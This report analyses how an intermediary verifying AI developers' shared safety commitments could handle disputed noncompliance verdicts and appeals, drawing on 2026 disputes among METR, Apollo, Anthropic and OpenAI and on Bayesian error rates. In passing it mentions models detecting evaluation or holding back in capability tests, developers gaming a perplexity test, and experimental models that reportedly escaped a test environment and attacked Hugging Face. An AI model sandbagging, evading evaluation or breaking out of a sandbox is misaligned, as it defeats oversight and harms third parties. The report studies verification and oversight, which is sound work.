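# Disputed verdicts and appeals when an intermediary reports an AI developer noncompliant

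## What is a noncompliance verdict, and what would it set in motion?

A noncompliance verdict is an outside body's formal statement that an AI developer broke a safety commitment it made to its rivals. These commitments come from an agreement among competing AI companies, called the member developers. Each member promises the others that it will take some precaution and lets the outside body, called the intermediary, check that it does. The intermediary sees confidential information at every member but tells the others only whether the member kept its promises. It reports this in attestations, each of which states whether a named developer met a particular commitment during a particular period. An attestation that the developer did not meet the commitment is a noncompliance verdict, and the developer it names is the accused developer.

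No agreement of this kind with a working appeal process is known among AI developers. Companies in other industries, and states under arms-control treaties, have had to settle similar accusations for decades. In AI, the verdict and its consequences still have to be designed.

A developer that thinks some step in training is dangerous gains little by holding back alone, since a competitor may take the same step a month later and win the customers. If all developers hold back, each keeps its place in the market and everyone is safer. But a company looking only to its narrow interests would do better still by going ahead while the others wait. A promise to wait is therefore useful only to the extent that the others believe it, and they cannot see the training because it happens inside the company's own data centres.

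AI developers could show one another their internal records, but this would give competitors useful information. In November 2026, OpenAI published one series of measurements of its own models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that competitors can see more clearly from the numbers where OpenAI stands, but he judged the disclosure worthwhile for the sake of shared safety measures. Checking a promise about training might require disclosing far more, including training logs, unreleased models and perhaps code. An intermediary lets a company show these things to somebody who does not compete with it.

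The following example is modelled on a proposal in Pachocki's post. Suppose several developers agree not to train any model past a shared limit until researchers reach a certain milestone in monitoring AI systems. The limit is set in log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Lower scores are better, so a developer breaks the agreement if its model scores below the limit, set here at 0.70 for illustration. The milestone is a working successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Every quarter, the intermediary issues an attestation for each member. One quarter, its staff find a model that seems to score 0.69.

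### From finding to consequence

A dispute over that model would pass through seven stages, if the agreement were a careful one.

1. Preliminary finding: the intermediary's staff record the score, how they measured it and which commitment it seems to break. Nobody else knows yet, and the finding has no effect.
2. Notice: the intermediary tells the accused developer what it has found, in enough detail for an answer. That means at least the model, the training run and the test.
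3. Reply: the accused developer answers within a fixed time. It can bring its own measurement, argue that the score does not count, or admit the breach and offer to stop.
4. Verdict: the intermediary weighs the reply and issues either a clean attestation or a noncompliance verdict.
5. Disclosure: the other members learn the result, along with as much of the evidence as the agreement allows.
6. Appeal: someone who had no part in the finding looks again at whatever the accused developer contests.
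7. Consequence: if the verdict stands, the agreement's remedies apply. These might be closer inspection, a payment, expulsion, or the release of the other members from their own promise.

If a verdict is disclosed before the appeal is decided, rivals who hear that a company has passed the limit learn something about its progress, and they cannot unlearn it if the appeal succeeds. Withholding the verdict until the appeal is over protects the accused developer, but it also means the other members keep following an agreement that one of them may have broken.

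How much that matters depends on how fast the technology moves, which at present is fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, covers the scores OpenAI had published for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken a developer eleven months at the older rate, but takes less than seven weeks at the newer one. During a three-month appeal, the accused developer in the example could lower its log-perplexity by about another 0.04, roughly four times the overshoot it is accused of. The newer rate is based on less than a year of one company's models, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, an appeal that would be quick for commercial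 litigation could be slow here.

### Facts, meaning and access

The accused developer's grounds for disputing a verdict matter as much as the timing. The developer may dispute the facts, for example if the intermediary measured 0.69 and the company's own engineers get 0.71. If both sides accept the test, a third party can rerun it, which has a decent chance of settling the dispute.

The parties can accept the same score, say 0.69, and still disagree about what the agreement means. The company may argue that the model was a research experiment no customer ever used, and that the agreement covers only models meant for use. It may argue that its score looks low because of the way its software cuts text into pieces. Or it may argue that its new monitoring method already meets the milestone, so the limit had lapsed before the training run began. Running the test again would not settle any of these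 arguments. Someone has to interpret the agreement, and skill at measuring models does not particularly qualify an engineer to do that.

Other disputes are about whether the intermediary saw enough to judge. The company may have shown it the finished model but none of the versions saved during training, or given it a table of scores without letting outsiders run the test. The developer might complain that the intermediary never looked at the log that shows it complied, while the intermediary says it asked for the log and got nothing. Who is right should affect the outcome, because a company shouldn't benefit from a gap in the evidence that it created, and an intermediary shouldn't report a company noncompliant because of missing evidence it never tried to get.

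Access disputes also affect which verdicts an attestation should allow. If the only options are "met" and "not met", an intermediary that has seen half the evidence must guess. A third option, that it could not determine compliance, would be more honest. But it would also give a company with something to hide a reason to aim for that verdict, unless receiving it repeatedly had consequences.

One case could involve all three objections. A developer might first contest the number, then dispute the wording after losing the re-test, and, if that fails too, complain that the intermediary never saw the right files. An agreement can shorten this sequence by requiring the accused developer to raise every objection in its first reply, but the notice must then be detailed enough for the developer to do so.

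### The White House accord

The leading American developers have one set of joint safety commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The executives who signed were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for the company that news reports call xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

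It contains four commitments. Each company is to put in place internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company deals with the problems they identify.

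The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each company will form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House, via Reuters, on a weaker commitment that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance with the accord.

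The reported terms cover very little of the seven stages. If an auditor concluded that one signatory's controls do not work, it would report to a committee of that signatory's own board, which is supposed to get the problem fixed. The terms give the other five companies no right to hear about it, and they include no procedure for a company that thinks its auditor is wrong and no penalty for one that ignores its auditor. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signing came with no enforcement mechanisms. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for anyone to get into models this complex, which, if true, would be a problem for any intermediary.

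More fundamentally, a verdict addressed to rivals would serve no purpose under the accord because a lapse by one company does not release the others from their promises. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the accord, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". None of the six made its promise to hold back conditional on the others doing the same.

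The accord does not name the auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out, and Stan observes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. Two people from the audit trade have complained about the lack of rules for it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a practising auditor argued that a credible market protects those who do the work properly from competitors who undercut them. Both have an interest in the answer (Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance), but the worry is sound. When a company picks and pays its own auditor, an auditor known for adverse findings may get little work. An intermediary that answers to all the members together would face less of that pressure.

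### A common limit, and how to measure it

The accord does have one outward-looking clause, in which the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited that commitment in November when he endorsed Pachocki's post. The post comes much closer to a promise that rivals could break.

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring written-out reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities as models enter the window between roughly 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the passage in full. In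 that passage, Pachocki assigns nobody to check the limits and provides for no finding against a developer that crosses them. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, defending Pachocki's post online, stressed that it was not yet a specific proposal.

The metric has an exact definition. A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

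log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)],

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all those before it. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a typical probability of about one half. Developers also call the quantity cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss when they measure it on a model fresh from its first and largest round of training, in which it learns only to predict text.

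The score depends on N, the number of tokens, and companies cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so the bracketed sum is −900 for both. If one company's software cuts the passage into 1,200 tokens, its model scores 0.75 and complies with a limit of 0.70. If the other company's software cuts it into 1,500, its model scores 0.60, well below the limit, and is noncompliant. Shavit, Barak and Achiam replied that the adjustment is not hard, and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens does remove this particular distortion. But the agreement has to specify the correction beforehand, or the first verdict will lead to an avoidable dispute about what the limit means.

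The choice of test text is harder. OpenAI measured its models on material from its own codebase. An intermediary could not score a rival's model on that text unless OpenAI shared it, and the rival could fairly object that OpenAI's models have an advantage on OpenAI's code. The sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the published curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but a small sample still leaves room for honest disagreement about the second decimal place, on which the whole accusation in the example rests.

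A developer might also game a test that uses a neutral text. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily worsen its model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics are easier to game, but granted that deliberately sabotaging performance on a given dataset would be trivial. The natural defence is to keep the test text secret from the members. But a developer that wants to contest a score of 0.69 will ask to see the text, and the intermediary can hardly use it again after that.

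Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would miss much of what the limit is for, because it doesn't measure the effects of post-training, the later work that turns a raw predictor into a system that reasons and carries out tasks. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between came from post-training. A developer could have made that progress while keeping its promise to stay within a shared limit on loss.

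Anthropic's chief executive has been the most vocal advocate of slowing frontier development. According to Mowshowitz's account of 30 November, the company had said it preferred capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, but had not named a specific metric to replace perplexity. Capability evaluations do measure the gains from post-training. Pachocki argues against relying on them because nobody may yet be testing for the next important capabilities, and because models are getting better at detecting when they are being evaluated.

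The choice between a limit on loss and a limit on capabilities changes which disputes an intermediary will face. Under a limit on loss, the parties will argue over tokens, test texts and decimals, and good drafting can narrow most of these disputes in advance. Under a limit on capabilities, they will argue over whether the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, and whether the model was holding back. More careful drafting would do less to settle those disputes, because failing to find a capability never quite proves that it is absent.

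## How have AI developers and outside evaluators disagreed so far?

Outside groups already disagree with AI developers about what models can do and whether companies keep their commitments. Four disputes from 2026 are public in some detail. METR twice challenged Anthropic's assessments of its own models' risks. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, complained about the access OpenAI was giving it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking a California law. None of these groups was an intermediary reporting to a company's rivals, so no other developer's obligations depended on who was right. But the disputes show what developers contest in practice and what happens when nobody is responsible for settling the disagreement.

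### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). A model that could do researchers' work might speed up the creation of dangerous technology, including more capable AI. Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had mostly become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

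METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. The most important question in the employee survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR also thought the framing might encourage reassuring answers. For example, the label above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

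METR also disputed how Anthropic counted the employees' answers. Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer. It also warned that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation, though it saw no reason to think this had happened here.

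METR's other main objection was that AI progress could speed up enormously without the full automation of research, which was all Anthropic had tried to rule out. METR argued that this could happen if models ran all the experiments while humans still chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. If an intermediary thought a developer was probably right but had not shown that it was, the intermediary would need a third verdict, as would one that had seen only half the evidence.

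Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement on 6 March, and the two discussed it in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The original version assessed the report as it then stood. The other took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, and dropped two objections, one about the missing answer and one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements in the survey question. METR published both and recommended that readers use the original. METR (2026) had also issued two versions of its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

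The only factual dispute was about the count, and correspondence resolved it. The other disputes were about whether the evidence was good enough, which no re-test could settle. Nobody had the authority to settle them either. METR could not make Anthropic redo the survey or withdraw its claim. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the whole review because METR was still piloting the process, but it did not use the veto and redacted nothing.

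### How close is 1.97 to 2?

The dispute over the August report concerned a numerical threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as new among the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, this pace is compared with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies as soon as Anthropic either observes such a doubling or expects one.

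The threshold is an early warning, and crossing it breaks no promise. When it is reached, Anthropic plans to take precautions such as recording critical development work and testing its models' alignment more systematically. A late determination could therefore delay those precautions.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but a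 reader told only that the factor is below 2 might well imagine 1.3, and would have no reason to suspect that Anthropic itself was unsure.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. So the two sides roughly agreed on the most likely answer, but differed over how much doubt Anthropic should have admitted in public. An attestation with only two possible results would not have shown that doubt.

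METR published a second study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which got more press coverage. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from this study and the text of Anthropic's policy that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied to METR on X that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

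Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings for investors changed quickly. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that Anthropic did not think this model met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

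The dates don't really support reading Anthropic's filing of 10 November as giving in to METR. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had told investors that the threshold might be imminent, though METR had been working inside the company since August and may have influenced it privately. Anthropic also didn't concede METR's claim, which was about progress that had already happened by 15 July, while Anthropic's determination was a forecast. Nobody is obliged to establish whether the July models crossed the threshold, and the question is still open.

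Anthropic applies its own policy. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so. The determination appeared in the investor filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. It may have appeared in the filing partly because companies can be liable for misleading investors.

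### What had OpenAI promised Apollo?

Apollo and OpenAI's disagreement began before there were any findings to dispute. In November 2026, OpenAI invited Apollo into a programme that places outside evaluators inside the company. Six Apollo researchers were to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safety rules, and Apollo planned two public reports. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would provide "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (versions saved during training). OpenAI also offered relevant training data, monitoring systems, computing power and researchers who could explain what the evaluators were looking at.

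In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said on social media that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions during their talks.

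Part of the trouble is that OpenAI had made more than one promise about access. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The November announcement was narrower, because the word "selected" left the selection to OpenAI. Chen then spoke of "initial" access, suggesting that more might follow without specifying what or when. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that the access on offer was less than the announcement had promised, and that the announcement itself fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, another evaluator in the programme, said its own pilot had not provided employee-like access either.

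The dispute was about access, complicated by disagreement over what the promise meant. It is hard to judge from outside because the press reports quote OpenAI's announcement but not its contract with Apollo, and Chen did not say publicly what the initial access included. Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible assessment of this kind. It evidently knew this when it accepted them, but Meinke's complaint suggests that it then received less than it expected.

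The talks were still under way on 5 December, and neither news report mentions anyone with the power to set the scope if the two sides cannot agree. OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and it presents outside evaluators such as Apollo as the alternative. Nightingale's researchers warned that such limited access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo says its evaluators may publicly describe any constraints they meet, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant more access, although Apollo still could not report on anything it had not seen.

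METR had a better experience at Anthropic. Brinsa reports that the access METR received for its autumn work exceeded METR's expectations, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Neither evaluator could insist on seeing specific material, so the difference depended on what each company was willing to show.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's complaint was the only one of the four to allege a breach of law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce risks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, stressed that the companies choose the rules themselves.

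In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier would require particular precautions. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers in its documentation for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

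OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI said the newer framework, from May, explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. On that reading, the newer framework describes work OpenAI was already doing, and its tiers are not a separate duty.

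The disagreement was about whether one kind of assessment could replace another. The facts were hardly in dispute, since anybody could look for the tiers in the published documents. OpenAI's answer is at least arguable for cyber risks, which both frameworks cover. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by stating in May which existing evaluation would count towards which tier.

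Unlike the other three disputes, this one could reach a binding decision, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can ask a court to impose SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. No state action over the missing tiers is publicly known. But Bonta has pursued OpenAI over a separate incident in July, when its experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued in mid-November.

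The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The suit overlaps with the Midas Project's complaint, because the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. A court may therefore decide whether OpenAI kept its promises without deciding whether it should have published the tiers.

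The state also alleges that OpenAI frustrated the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are one side's claims at the start of a lawsuit. If they are right, even a state that can legally demand evidence has struggled to get what Apollo hoped to receive voluntarily.

### Do disputes go public for lack of a forum?

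The obvious explanation for the publicity is that the parties had no other forum for their disputes. This fits the Apollo case best. Meinke posted his complaint, Chen answered it publicly, Nightingale circulated a memo, and Axios journalists asked OpenAI's chief financial officer about the matter, who replied that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. The publicity could put pressure on OpenAI, but it could not decide how much Apollo should see.

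The February review fits less well. Nobody had authority to decide that dispute either, but METR and Anthropic dealt with it mostly in private, and the public learned of it only after METR had finished. They had a routine of a list of objections, time to answer, a draft, and a revised version for points that Anthropic was expected to correct. This seems to work without a judge when the developer is willing to make corrections and not much depends on the result. It might fail if an accusation could release a company's rivals from their own promises.

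A dispute can become public even when a court is available to resolve it, as happened in California. Bonta took his case to court and also announced the suit in the California Attorney General's Office's press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The Midas Project, by contrast, spoke to the press because it cannot impose penalties under SB 53 and needed to persuade someone who could act. Unlike press coverage, a court can end a dispute with a decision that binds both sides.

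The evidence is also biased, because disputes that stay private can't be studied, and evaluators and developers may have quietly settled or buried many of them. Besides its veto over the February review, Anthropic could have blocked a lighter METR review of another section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company requested no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a developer did use such a veto, outsiders might never learn of the disagreement.

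The cases therefore suggest only that disputes become public and tend to stay unresolved when private correspondence fails and nobody can give a ruling. Unresolved disputes would do more damage under an agreement between rivals than they have so far. If Apollo had been checking a promise that OpenAI made to Anthropic and Google, those companies would now have to use a social media post, a denial and a memo to decide whether to keep their own promises.

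## How often would a verdict be wrong, and which error costs more?

When rivals hear that a developer has broken its promise, how much they should believe the report depends on both the accuracy of the intermediary's test and how common violations are. If violations are rare enough, most accusations will be wrong even when the test is good.

The intermediary can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a noncompliance verdict against a developer that did comply. A false negative is a clean attestation for a developer that did not. How often each happens depends on three rates:

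- The base rate, b, is the share of attestation periods in which a violation really occurs.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of those violations that the intermediary reports.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of compliant periods in which it reports a violation anyway.

Correct verdicts make up a share b × d of all attestations, and mistaken verdicts a share (1 − b) × f. The chance that a verdict is right is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

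P(violation | verdict) = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

This is Bayes' rule. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) applied it to accusations of cheating on arms-control treaties.

Nobody knows the three rates for promises between AI developers, so these numbers are illustrative. Six developers each receive one attestation a quarter, or 24 a year in total. The intermediary detects 90% of violations and wrongly accuses a compliant developer 2% of the time.

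If violations occur in 1% of periods, 100 of every 10,000 attestations concern real violations, and the intermediary reports 90 of them. It also wrongly reports 198 of the 9,900 that concern compliant developers, so only 90 of its 288 noncompliance verdicts, or 31%, are right. If violations occur in 5% of periods, the same test yields 450 correct verdicts and 190 mistaken ones, so 70% are right.

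Two rivals could read the same verdict, agree about the quality of the test, and still reasonably disagree about whether the accused developer cheated, because one of them trusted the developer more beforehand. O'Neill thought this could have divided American officials and arms-control advocates over Soviet compliance even if they had agreed on the strength of the evidence.

Clean attestations are wrong far less often than reports of noncompliance, mostly because violations are rare. At a 1% base rate of violations, only about one in a thousand clean attestations is wrong. An intermediary that issued them without looking at anything would still be right 99% of the time.

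If all six developers comply for a whole year, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. Over two years it is 62%. So the members should expect to need their dispute process fairly soon, even if none of them cheats. These figures assume that a mistake in one quarter doesn't make one in the next more likely. If the cause is something lasting, such as the way one company's software cuts text into tokens, mistakes will cluster. In the extreme case, the chance of any false accusation in the year falls to about 11%, but any developer falsely accused is accused every quarter.

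### Why a detection rate means little by itself

In 1979, US defense secretary Harold Brown described how American intelligence agencies rated their ability to verify treaties. They gave their top rating, "high confidence", when they had a 90% chance of detecting a violation. The intermediary in the example would get the same rating, even though 69% of its verdicts are wrong at the lower base rate.

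O'Neill objects to ratings of this kind because an inspector can detect every violation by accusing everybody. He instead describes a test by a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for each amount of evidence the inspector might demand. An inspector who demands more evidence moves down the curve, which lowers both rates. A better test has a higher curve, so the inspector can catch more violations while making fewer false accusations.

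Suppose the limit on log-perplexity is 0.70, as in the earlier example, the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the intermediary reports any score of 0.69 or lower. The intermediary would wrongly report a compliant developer whose true score is exactly 0.70 about 2% of the time. It would catch a model with a true score of 0.68 about 98% of the time, but one at 0.69 only half the time and one at 0.695 only 16% of the time. If it reported only scores of 0.685 or lower, it would wrongly report the compliant developer about 0.1% of the time, but it would miss about one in six of the models at 0.68.

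Even a rough calculation like this would be hard for a limit on capabilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage, so many important properties may remain hard to verify even if inspectors are certain they have the right model.

### What a second test adds

Requiring a second test to agree with the first also reduces false accusations. If the two tests err independently, both will wrongly flag a compliant developer only 0.04% of the time (2% of 2%). At a 1% base rate, a noncompliance verdict that needs both tests is right about 95% of the time, up from 31%. The chance of a false accusation in a year of full compliance drops from 38% to about 1%. But the two tests together detect only 81% of violations, so the intermediary misses 19% of them instead of 10%.

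O'Neill gives an example from nuclear test bans. When a seismic network detects a tremor that may have been an explosion, inspectors drill at the site and look for radioactivity. The drilling almost eliminates false accusations, but some real explosions will be missed.

The gain depends on how the intermediary combines the tests. If it issued a verdict whenever either test pointed to a violation, it would detect 99% of violations, but only about 20% of its verdicts would be right. It would make sense for the intermediary to open an inquiry when either test points to a violation and to issue a verdict only when both do.

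The 95% figure also depends heavily on the two tests' errors being independent. If the second test repeats 10% of the first one's false findings of noncompliance instead of 2%, a verdict backed by both is right about 80% of the time. If it repeats half of them, the verdict is right only 45% of the time.

Two tests that share data or methods will tend to make the same mistakes. If two laboratories score a model on the same small sample of text, any oddity in the sample will affect both results, and if both correct for tokens with the same faulty formula, they will get the same wrong number. Tests can also miss the same violation if they rely on the same doctored training log.

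Measuring again also doesn't help when the intermediary has misread the agreement. In 1987, the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of arms agreements, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such agreements, answered each point. By O'Neill's count, six of the twelve disputes were about facts alone, two were mainly about the meaning of the treaty, and two were about both. The 2% in the example covers only measurement errors, so the true rate of wrong verdicts would be higher.

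Some proposed checks on AI developers would be less alike. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "largely independent" layers of verification for states that want to oversee each other's use of thousands of AI chips. The layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A power sensor and a whistleblower, for example, are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But independence is so far a design goal. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, so nobody can say how often two layers would fail together.

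War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each added assurance measure in AI arms control may reveal strategically valuable information. A second tester that shares no data with the first needs its own access to the developer's secrets, and developers may object to that access more than to the test itself.

### Who pays for a mistake?

The two errors hurt different people, and some parties can even gain from them.

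| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Accused developer (or, for a false negative, the undetected violator) | Loses reputation, perhaps money, and some secrecy about its progress | Keeps whatever lead it gained by cheating |
| Its rivals | May give up an agreement that was working, but gain from a competitor's trouble | Hold back while a competitor moves ahead |
| Intermediary | Loses credibility and may face a lawsuit | Loses credibility if the violation comes to light, otherwise nothing |
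| Public | May lose a safety measure for no reason | Faces the danger that the limit should have prevented, while believing itself protected |

If the intermediary wrongly reports a developer noncompliant, it will hear at once from the company's lawyers and public relations department, but a violation it misses may never come to light. An intermediary that cared only about its own reputation would therefore report too few violations. Some rival developers might instead favor a verdict of noncompliance on too little evidence, especially one that regrets joining the agreement and would welcome a reason to leave. Neither the intermediary nor the rivals should be free to decide, case by case, how much evidence a verdict requires.

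### How sure is sure enough?

Once the two errors have a cost, it is possible to work out how sure the intermediary should be. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the developer broke its commitment. Let C_FP be the cost of reporting a developer that complied, and C_FN the cost of staying silent about one that did not. Reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The intermediary should report when silence costs more, which is when

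p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before it upholds a finding. If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally harmful, the standard is 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful, it is 90%.

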